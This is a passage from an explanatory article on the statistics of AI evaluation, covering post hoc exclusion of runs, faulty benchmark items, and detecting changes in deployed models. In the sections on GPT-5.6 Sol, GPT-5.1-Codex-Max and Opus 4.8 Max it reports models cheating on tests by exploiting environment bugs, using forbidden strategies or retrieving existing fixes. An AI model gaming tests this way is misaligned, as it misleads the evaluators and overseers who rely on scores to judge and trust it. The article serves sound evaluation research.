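Miao and colleagues estimate it with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They run agents with opposing and neutral views, record every specification the agents try, and discard those that fail review. For the immigration question, this produced 4,392 specifications at a cost of about $100. The middle 95% of results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. On average, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the confidence interval of a single analysis.

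They then calculated m-values for the analyses that human teams had reported on the same question. If the teams had picked at random from the agents' specifications, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting. The excess could also arise because about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried. An m-value depends on which agents, instructions and reviewers generated the comparison set, although a second agent system gave very similar values.

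A list of choices drawn up in advance may also leave out decisions that agents make in their code but don't mention in their reports. Balaji and colleagues' tool therefore builds its list from the code and reports of finished analyses, and people check the resulting categories against the source.

Another method tests directly whether the results influenced the choice of analysis. Gelman and Loken's difficulty was that nobody can observe what a researcher would have done with different data. An agent is a program, so an analyst can reset it and run it again. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes how to replay an agent on many resampled versions of the data and record which analysis it chooses each time. The key quantity is the selection multiplier,

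*λ* = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when the data favor it) / (how often it chooses the analysis overall).

If the data don't influence the choice, *λ* is 1. Suppose the agent chooses a certain prompt version in 30% of all replays, but in 60% of the replays where that version shows a large gap. Then *λ* is 60/30, or 2. By Bayes' rule, a large gap is twice as likely when the agent chooses this version as it is in general, so a p-value of 0.03 should become about 0.06.

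The correction covers only choices that the agent makes itself. If an operator gives the agent ten sets of instructions and publishes one of the reports, replaying the agent with the instructions for that report will not reveal the other nine. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this kind of search by having researchers commit to a test on a model that does not exist yet.

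## Excluding runs and test items after seeing results

An operator who has settled on a model, a prompt and a number of runs can still change the score by choosing which results to count. Post hoc exclusion means dropping runs, test items or models by a rule chosen after seeing the results. In the earlier example of a model that had long passed a test half the time, 60 passes in 100 runs gave a p-value of 0.057. If the operator finds a reason to drop one of the 40 failures, 60 passes in 99 runs give a p-value of 0.044, which is significant. Simmons and colleagues did not include post hoc exclusion in their simulations.

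Operators can't keep every result, though. If a server fails during a run and the operator counts that as a wrong answer, the score partly measures the server's reliability.

### What operators leave out

| What the operator drops | When this is reasonable | How it can bias the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The test measures ability, and a refusal says little about ability | A model that refuses mostly hard questions scores higher |
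| Unparsable answers | The scoring script can't read a correct answer in an unexpected form | Hard questions lead to longer answers, which more often hit a length limit before reaching a conclusion |
| Crashed runs | The server failed, not the model | Long tasks have more time to crash and are also harder |
| Rule-breaking runs | Passing through a loophole doesn't show that the model can do the task | A model may look for loopholes mainly when it is stuck |
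| Faulty or leaked items | No correct answer could pass, or the model has already seen the solution | Reviewers mostly look for faults in items that a model failed |
| Whole models | The operator can't get a reliable measurement | The chart shows only models that are easy to measure |

Excluding runs does not bias the score if the reason for exclusion is unrelated to whether the run would have passed. Suppose a model passes 80% of 50 short tasks and 20% of 50 long ones, for a true score of 50%. If 20 of the long runs crash at random, the operator is left with 40 passes in 50 short runs and 6 passes in 30 long ones. Dropping the crashed runs gives 46 out of 80, or 57.5%, because the remaining runs include too few long tasks. Counting the crashes as failures gives 46%. Rerunning the crashed tasks would bring the expected score back to 50%.

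The last row of the table applies to METR's time horizons page. METR publishes a model's figure once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a figure. This policy keeps bad measurements off the chart, but it also makes models that behave strangely during testing less likely to appear there.

### One hundred runs and three scores

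Suppose a model makes 100 runs, of which 50 pass, 30 fail and 20 are flagged for some problem. The operator has three obvious choices:

| Treatment of the 20 flagged runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50/100 | 50% |
| Drop them | 50/80 | 62.5% |
| Count them as passes | 70/100 | 70% |

If a rival model scored 60% with no flagged runs, the operator could put either model ahead by choosing a rule.

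The outer figures are bounds, because the score on all 100 runs would have been between 50% and 70% whatever the 20 flagged runs would have shown without the problem. The middle figure is correct only if the flagged runs would have passed at the same rate as the others, and nothing in the data can confirm that. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of runs flagged, so an operator can usually ignore how flagged runs are counted when they make up 2% of the total, but not when they make up 20%.

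Chance variation adds uncertainty beyond these bounds. The 95% interval for the lower bound of 50% starts at about 40%, and the interval for the upper bound of 70% ends at about 79%. More runs would narrow these intervals but not the 20-point gap between the bounds, because the same share of new runs would have the same problem. To narrow that gap, the operator has to find out what results the flagged runs would have produced without the problem, usually by fixing it and running them again.

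### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it detected cheating.

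| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest. The interval in the middle row extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Its upper end is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model.

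METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours, which rules out the two larger estimates and much of the interval around the smallest. The standard estimate also depends on how much cheating METR detected, since an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR added that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

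METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. Results can therefore also drop out of the public record at the approval stage.

METR followed a standing rule, so it can't be accused of choosing the 11.3-hour figure because it preferred that result. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A standing rule makes such comparisons more consistent, but whether the figure is useful depends on what the reader wants to know. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules when it is free to break them, while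 counting it as success measures how often the model satisfies the scoring script by any means. The stricter figure may suit someone deciding whether to trust the model with unsupervised work. But it may be much too low for someone estimating how dangerous the model could be, who needs to know what it could do if it stopped taking shortcuts.

Testing with the loopholes closed can be a more direct way to answer this last question. Opus 4.8 Max, a version of Anthropic's Claude, scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, but Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited the runs and found that in 63% of the successful ones the model had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. Counting those runs as failures would reduce the score to about 32%, and dropping them would give about 71%. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the model scored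 73.0%.

The strict rule would have greatly understated what the model could do without the shortcut. Dropping the runs gave a close estimate, but that may be a coincidence, since the method works only if the model would have solved the tasks it looked up about as often as the others. Closing the loopholes also changed the comparison between models. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, and its gap with Opus grew from 12 points to 19. Cursor ran the audit, so it had a potential conflict of interest, although the result was unfavorable to its own model.

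### Why each exclusion counts more on long tasks

In METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, scoring 14 of 385 runs (about 4%) as failures because of cheating reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. An automated monitor had flagged 27 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed those 14.

METR also found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous and recalculated the horizon without them. The four combinations of these choices gave the following estimates, of which the top left is the official one:

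| | All tasks | Without the seven faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counted as failure | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counted as success | 3 h 48 min | 5 h 15 min |

The largest estimate is almost twice the smallest. All four lie inside the official 95% interval, which runs from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR judged that none would change its view of the model's risks.

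These few runs had a large effect because METR has few tasks near the length where a strong model starts to fail. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, where the leading models' horizons lay in 2025. With 14 tasks, re-scoring one pass as a failure lowers the success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if there were 140. Very short tasks add little information about the horizon, because a strong model passes nearly all of them whatever its horizon is.

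Such exclusions matter much less for the long-run trend. In a METR (2026) note, one of the method's main authors writes that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, but stands by the finding that horizons double every six to seven months. At that pace, the 28% increase from dropping the seven faulty tasks equals a little over two months of progress. That could easily change which company appears to lead, but it hardly affects a trend that covers several years and horizons from seconds to hours.

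### Faulty items in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. Experienced software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers cited the scores in their announcements for a year and a half before OpenAI reported that many of the remaining tasks were faulty too.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

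- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that the instructions didn't mention, such as a particular function name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, not to the other 362. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI described the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84%. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%, so it failed 15 of the 500 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82.

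Leaked solutions are one likely explanation. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name that the hidden tests require. More capable models may also fill in the missing requirements more accurately.

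The effect of excluding the faulty tasks therefore depends on when someone does it. Excluding them would have raised o3's score, because the audit selected tasks that o3 often failed. Claude Opus 5 would score between 96.4% and 100% on the remaining 418 tasks, depending on how many of its 15 failures were on faulty tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, without recalculating any scores.

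OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Dashboards that had switched to SWE-Bench Pro, such as CAIS's, now have the same problem with the new test.

### Looking for faults only where a model failed

OpenAI chose the tasks for its first audit because its own model had failed them. METR also found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs, in its case from an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both looked at failures because expert review is expensive and a task that no correct answer can pass will show up among the failures. But this method can't find tasks that are too easy to pass, and it can favor the model whose failures the auditors read.

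Suppose models A and B each pass 400 of 500 items. They fail 70 of the same items, and each fails another 30 that the other passes. An auditor reviews only the 100 items that A failed, finds faults in half of them, and excludes those 50. A now passes 400 of 450 items, or 88.9%. B had passed 15 of the excluded items, so it now passes 385 of 450, or 85.6%. The models' scores now differ by 3.3 points, even though every exclusion was justified. If the auditor also reviewed the 30 items that only B failed and excluded half of those, both models would score 88.5%.

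METR called its review "a highly biased procedure" for this reason, and checked the effect on another model, GPT-5. Dropping the seven tasks raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%, so the comparison between them did not change. Both models come from OpenAI and may tend to fail the same tasks, so a rival company's model would have been a stronger check. These cases show that auditors start from failures, but not that any auditor examined a favored model's failures more closely than a rival's.

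Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. They compare a new test with an established one, and sometimes use a third test to settle disagreements between the two. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* reports the effect for a test that detects two kinds of bacteria. After the researchers rechecked the disagreements for one of the two, the share of infected samples that the test detected rose from 91% to 100%, and the share of uninfected samples it correctly cleared rose from 96% to 100%. Some of those corrections may well be right, but nobody rechecked the samples on which the first two tests agreed, where both could have been wrong, so the recheck could hardly make the new test look worse. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts generally advise against the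 practice because it gives biased estimates.

Auditors can avoid the bias by selecting items without reference to any one model. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of many models together, then flags items whose results don't fit those estimates. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One leading model's answers matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests that it was trained on the benchmark or overfit to it. Correcting the labels would lower that model's score relative to the rest.

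Auditing everything is also becoming practical. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes AI agents that audited 168 benchmarks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database questions in which correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of the methods.

### Crashes and other infrastructure errors

Researchers usually reach a model through a provider's servers, which cause many errors. The research group Epoch AI ran several open models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests when they received too many, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and some had lower length limits than they advertised. These problems were noticeably worse for a newer model, GLM-4.6, than for established ones. An operator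 who counts errors as failures can therefore underrate models in their first weeks, when readers are most interested in them.

Epoch AI wanted to measure the providers in this experiment, so it tried each question up to three times and counted any remaining error as a failure. On its public benchmark pages, it reports a score only once no errors remain, except in extreme cases. Both rules suit their purposes, but they can give the same model different scores. Some errors are also hard to classify. For example, a model occasionally repeats itself until it reaches the length limit, which looks like a cut-off answer but is the model's own failure.

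Agent tests have more parts that can break. METR launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. These should take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because METR has to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair. METR does not say how many runs it restarts.

Rerunning failures that look like server problems can raise a model's score even if the server was working, because agents don't get the same result every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a model's score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 runs, and the operator reruns ten of the failures because of a suspected server problem. If the server wasn't to blame, about five will pass, and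 the score will rise to about 55%. The operator can prevent this by applying the same test for server problems to passing runs and rerunning any that it flags.

Developers sometimes leave out tasks that their own systems can't run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, with 23 of the 500 tasks omitted because their reference solutions did not reliably pass on OpenAI's infrastructure. This is a fairly safe reason for exclusion, since it doesn't depend on what GPT-5 did. Even so, GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%. OpenAI's older model o3 scored 69.1% with the same omissions, so its full score could have been anywhere from 65.9% to 70.5%. GPT-5 beats o3 even in the worst case, but it could be above or below a rival that scored 73% on all 500.

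Epoch AI leaves 16 tasks out of its SWE-bench Verified evaluation and states on the benchmark's page that the omission could change a score by at most 3.2 points. It expects the real effect to be far smaller, because models had solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once elsewhere. Leaving out all 16 changed GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Rules, blinding and full accounting

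The simplest protection is to write the exclusion rules before the first run. For each problem in the table at the start of this section, the operator states how to detect it, who decides in doubtful cases, and whether the run counts as a failure, is repeated, or is excluded. METR's rule, for example, is to re-score an attempt as a failure if unambiguous cheating made it look successful. Registering the rules publicly lets outsiders check whether the operator followed them.

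Written rules don't cover every problem, and people still have to apply them. Operators can reduce bias in those decisions by hiding the scores from the people who make them. A reviewer judging whether a task is faulty needs the instructions, the tests and the reference solution, but not the names of the models that failed it. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI asked five engineers per task to form a judgment from these materials before looking at any model's attempts. The review was only partly blind, because an automated filter that read the attempts had already chosen the 286 tasks. Still, the engineers often found tests that were too lenient, which an audit of failures alone would tend to miss.

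Reviewers are harder to blind when they are judging rule-breaking, because they have to read what the model did. The operator can still remove the model's name and the result, and mix in runs that the monitor did not flag. More than one person should judge each run. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that when clinicians check an AI judge's work, they rate cases without seeing its scores or one another's ratings, and that researchers decide beforehand how to resolve disagreements. It cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists, using the same guidelines, showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. If reviewers of AI runs disagree as much, a score will depend on who reviewed the flags.

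Clinical trials offer a model for reporting. Researchers normally analyze all patients in the groups they were assigned to, including patients who stopped taking the drug. Patients who feel worse are more likely to stop, so leaving them out would make the drug look better than it is. A dashboard operator could similarly account for every run it launched by reporting how many passed, failed, crashed, were restarted or broke the rules. Readers could then calculate the bounds on the score. The operator would still need a rule for handling crashed runs in the main score, and counting them all as failures would penalize a model for crashes caused by its provider's servers.

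If the choice of rule matters, the operator can publish the result under each one, as METR did for Sol. Anthropic did something similar for a rule with an adjustable threshold. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated the probability that the model had memorized each of its solutions to SWE-bench tasks, then plotted the pass rate at every possible cutoff. The model kept a substantial lead throughout. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and Anthropic could not measure the effect.

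Corrections made after publication should apply to every model. When an operator removes a faulty item, it needs to recalculate all the scores, give the benchmark a new version number and keep the old figures available. If it has stored the result of each item, this takes almost no extra testing. Changes to the test environment require much more, because the models have to run again. Epoch AI upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, which raised scores significantly. It labeled the new version 2.0.0, reran only key models, and by default shows only results from that version onward. This avoids mixing incompatible scores, but it removes the models that were not rerun from the default chart.

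Diagnostic researchers sometimes take a more conservative approach. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports an investigation of the disagreements between the test and the comparison method, but does not use the findings to recalculate the test's accuracy. An operator who finds faults by reading one model's failures could likewise publish them and leave the main score unchanged until someone has audited the other items.

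## Detecting whether a deployed model has changed

A daily tracker compares one product with its own past, rather than comparing several models as a leaderboard does. The tracker's operator wants to know whether the product has changed and, if so, when.

Pooling all the data since the first day is a poor way to detect a change in a deployed model. Suppose a model passes 58% of its runs, the operator makes 50 runs a day, and a gambler starts with one unit of capital and bets against the model, with stakes sized for a 10-point drop in the pass rate. While nothing changes, the gambler loses about 63% of the remaining capital on a typical day. If the pass rate falls to 48% after 100 days, the capital then grows by a factor of about 2.7 a day, but the gambler needs roughly another 100 days to get back to one unit. To catch a change quickly, the operator has to discard old evidence that the model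 was working well.

### False alarms and delays

Trackers also need a different measure of error. The average run length is the average time until the first false alarm if nothing ever changes. The detection delay is the average time between a real change and the alarm. Testing each day's results separately at the 5% level gives an average run length of 20 days. A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay.

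*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the monitoring of deployed models in these terms. It also lists changes outside the model that can shift a score, such as a new mix of users or new documents in the collection a system searches. An operator who reruns fixed tasks avoids the effect of a new mix of users.

### The cumulative sum chart, step by step

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. The operator first chooses a normal pass rate, here 58%, and a lower rate worth detecting, here 48%. Each run then gives a likelihood ratio. A pass counts as 0.48/0.58, or 0.83, and a failure as 0.52/0.42, or 1.24. The operator multiplies the day's 50 ratios together to get *L*ₙ and updates the chart:

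*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1).

If yesterday's value was below 1, the operator replaces it with 1, which discards the old evidence in the model's favor. The alarm goes off when *M*ₙ reaches a threshold, here 100.

| Day | Passes out of 50 | Day's ratio | Multiplied by | Chart value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.84 | 1 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 26 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 23 | 4.11 | 2.26 | 9.28 |
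| 5 | 24 | 2.75 | 9.28 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 23 | 4.11 | 25.5 | 105 |

The alarm goes off on day 6, although no single day was significantly below 58%. The chart last restarted on day 2, so day 2 is the best estimate of when the change began. If the operator has guessed both pass rates correctly, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) built a version from e-processes, the running measures of evidence described earlier. Each run's ratio in the example is also the result of a bet. If *X* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the ratio equals 1 + 0.41 × (0.58 − *X*). Each day, a new gambler starts with one unit and makes these bets from then on, looking for a change that began that day. The operator adds up all the gamblers' capital.

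If the pass rate is still 58% or higher, each gambler's expected capital is at most 1, so after *n* days the expected total is at most *n*. An alarm requires a total of at least 100, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 days. The CUSUM value is the capital of the richest gambler, which can't exceed the total, so an alarm based on CUSUM has the same guarantee. On day 6 of the example, the total is about 262.

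A traditional CUSUM needs a simulator or a long history to set its threshold, but the betting version needs only a limit on the possible scores and the correct normal average. It also works with partial-credit scores. If the size of the drop is unknown, the operator can average several charts with different stakes. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that each chart needs only a constant amount of memory.

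Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. The table gives rough detection delays for 50 runs a day, with the stake chosen to suit the size of each drop.

| Drop from 58% | False alarms at least 100 days apart on average | At least 1,000 days apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 days | 7 days |
| 4 points | 28 days | 42 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only about half, because capital compounds. But even the chart that allows more false alarms takes four weeks to detect a drop of 4 points.

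### The MarginLab alert of January 2026

MarginLab tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every day on a subset of SWE-Bench Pro. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the pseudonymous author qwesr123 explains that the tracker is meant to detect statistically significant declines, and that its makers started it because of a September 2025 postmortem in which Anthropic described earlier faults. In late January 2026, when the model was Claude Opus 4.5, the tracker reported such a decline, from a baseline of 58% to a 30-day figure of 54% over 655 runs.

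The tracker treats runs as independent and computes 95% intervals for daily, weekly and monthly pass rates, according to the method text quoted in a Hacker News discussion and reproduced on the site's front page. Assuming independence, the standard error for 655 runs is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.9 points. The drop is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.04, which would be significant at the 5% level in a single planned test.

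MarginLab checked its results repeatedly rather than running one planned test. Its 655 runs amount to about 13 full days at 50 tasks a day. Checking a running total daily for that long gives roughly a one in five chance of a false alarm, and checking the daily and weekly windows as well raises that chance further.

The calculation also treats the 58% as exact. One participant in the discussion objected that a proper test must include the uncertainty of both figures. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the drop would be only 1.5 standard errors. Even in a single test, the drop would be significant only if the baseline came from at least about 5,500 runs. At 50 runs a day, that would take 109 days, and Opus 4.5 had been out for only about two months. If the baseline was too high by luck, more recent runs can't correct it, so the error can keep triggering alarms.

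Another participant asked why the chart began on January 8 and whether that was an unusually good day. Others replied that testing may have started then. Choosing a baseline after seeing the data would be another forking path, but nothing in the discussion shows that MarginLab did so.

An opposite error makes the drop look weaker than it is. If the tracker reruns the same 50 tasks, some nearly always pass and others nearly always fail, so the daily score varies less than it would with 50 independent coin tosses. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, an analysis of 52,104 runs on another agent benchmark, found that differences between tasks accounted for 50% to 80% of the variation in results when tasks were attempted repeatedly (a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8).

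Treating repeated runs as independent makes intervals too narrow for a leaderboard, whose readers want to know about tasks in general. A tracker compares the same tasks before and after, so differences between tasks cancel out and an interval that assumes independence is too wide.

| Assumptions | Size of the 4-point drop |
|---|---|
| Independent runs, exact baseline | 2.1 standard errors |
| Independent runs, baseline also from 655 runs | 1.5 |
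| Same tasks, reliability 0.5, baseline from 655 runs | 2.1 |
| Same tasks, reliability 0.8, baseline from 655 runs | 3.3 |

Readers need the results for each task to tell which row applies. MarginLab could find out by shuffling whole days between the baseline and the recent period thousands of times and counting how often a drop this large appears. This method preserves the differences between tasks and allows for days when a server problem affects many runs at once.

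The test belongs to the SWE-bench family, and a SWE-bench co-author argued in the discussion that much of the movement could come from running only 50 tasks once a day. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, and mentioned overloaded servers as a source of random variation. Other participants answered that a tracker should measure the effects of overload, since users suffer from them too. Both positions are reasonable, because overload obscures changes in the model but also affects the service users pay for.

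The recommended design would need 30 to 60 times as many runs. The tracker's maker told Hacker News readers that running 50 tasks a day through Anthropic's API would cost about $100 to $150. At that rate, the recommended design would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab used a $200 monthly subscription instead. The maker conceded that the daily intervals, which extended about 14 points to each side, were "not super useful".

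A member of the Claude Code team then replied that the company had found a fault in the client software, introduced on January 26 and rolled back on January 28. At 50 runs a day, this fault could have affected at most 150 of the 655 runs. It could have caused the whole drop only by lowering the pass rate on those three days to about 41%, which would also have triggered the daily alarm. The fault may explain part of the drop, but the team member gave no estimate of its effect on the score, so the reply does not establish that the month-long decline was real.

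### When the measuring instrument changes

MarginLab always installs the latest release of Claude Code, so its score can change when Anthropic updates the client but not the model. This makes sense for a tracker of the whole product, but a reader can't attribute a drop to the model. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by 15 points across four scaffolds, almost four times the drop that MarginLab reported.

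An operator can distinguish a change in the deployed model from a change in the client by running an old, fixed version of the client alongside the current one. If only the current version's score falls, the client is the likely cause. As a second control, the operator can test an open model with unchanged weights on their own computer. If its score falls on the same day as the deployed model's, the operator should look for a fault in the test.

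The operator's own code changes too. Epoch AI keeps a dated log for its SWE-bench Verified evaluation. In March 2026 it changed how it gives tools to newer OpenAI models, raised the version number to 2.0.3, and recorded that it did not expect the change to affect existing scores. Readers can use such a log to check whether a jump in scores coincides with a new version, but confirming that the scores are comparable requires running the old and new code on the same model.

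Many trackers also use a second model to judge answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that the judge can be biased as long as its bias stays the same, because the bias cancels out when one compares ratings from before and after a change. A change entirely within the judge's blind spots would still go undetected. If the operator replaces the judge, the biases no longer cancel out. Operators should therefore save the original answers so that a new judge can regrade them.

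Kaplan recommends a null test, in which the operator compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how much apparent change noise alone can produce. In his experiments with two small open models, most of the noise came from the models' own answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

He also dealt with forking paths in a way that other operators could copy. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, the overall score did not change, but two of the seven shifted clearly. Because he had picked those two after seeing the results, he wrote new questions for them and reported only the results from those questions.

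Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers did not shift until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, its behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A tracker that tests a model only at its default reasoning setting could therefore miss a change that affects users who turn reasoning off to save money.

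Detecting that a model has changed costs much less than measuring the effects of the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token (a short piece of text) and records the probabilities the model assigned to it. The paper reports hourly monitoring of 189 commercial endpoints for over four months, which identified 37 suspected changes. The method costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

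These were suspected changes, and the two providers whose replies the paper reports, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details. Hourly monitoring on this scale also involves about half a million checks, so a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would still produce about five false alarms. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes of a real change, including further training, compressed weights and a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Users can't learn from a probability test whether any of these made the product worse, so the test works best as a signal to run a larger evaluation.

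### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

The best-known study of model drift shows how much the prompt and scoring rule can affect the apparent direction of a change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They already knew the versions were different, so they asked how the behavior had changed. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

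| Task and scoring | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, with an instruction to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| The same numbers without that instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Code that ran exactly as the model wrote it | 52% | 10% |
| Code that ran after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered through the LangChain software | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The June version usually put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one. With only 50 problems, that improvement is about 1.9 standard errors on a simple test, so it is weaker evidence than the 42-point drop. But the drop was mostly a change in formatting. In the LangChain test, the March version often failed to use the required format.

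The first version of the study checked only whether the model's code ran as written, and its 500 mathematics questions were all about prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also tested 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and concluded that both were equally bad at the task. They distinguished a model's capability from its behavior, which developers can change cheaply with further training.

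Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March version still scored 84%. The two results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30. About 95% of the composite numbers in the range have such a factor, and the March version could recognize at least some of these. The drop on the revised test is therefore real but depends heavily on the prompt. Without the instruction to think step by step, the drop was 9 points instead of 33, because the June version had mostly stopped following that instruction.

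One of the study's comparisons included a null test, which compared two runs of the same model version. Two runs of GPT-3.5 differed on 2.8% of answers to an opinion survey in March and 7.0% in June, but 27% of its answers changed between March and June. Randomness alone therefore can't explain the change. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

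### The winter break claim

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people work less in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by telling GPT-4 Turbo in the system prompt that it was either May or December, then giving it the same programming task. According to results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers for each month and a p-value below 0.0000003.

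At least one researcher who repeated the test found no significant difference, and Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven". A failed replication is informative only if it is large enough, and Lynch's figures suggest it needs about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the same effect.

Lynch's p-value is too small for a few extra looks at the data to explain, but it comes from only one prompt and one pair of months. Any small change to a system prompt might alter answer length by 5%. Comparing several other pairs of months, on several tasks, would have shown whether December was unusual. Shorter answers are also not necessarily lazier. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said that any change was unintentional, without confirming the seasonal explanation.

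### Real faults that evaluations missed

Demanding strong statistical evidence before investigating also has a cost. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes that made the product worse in March and April 2026:

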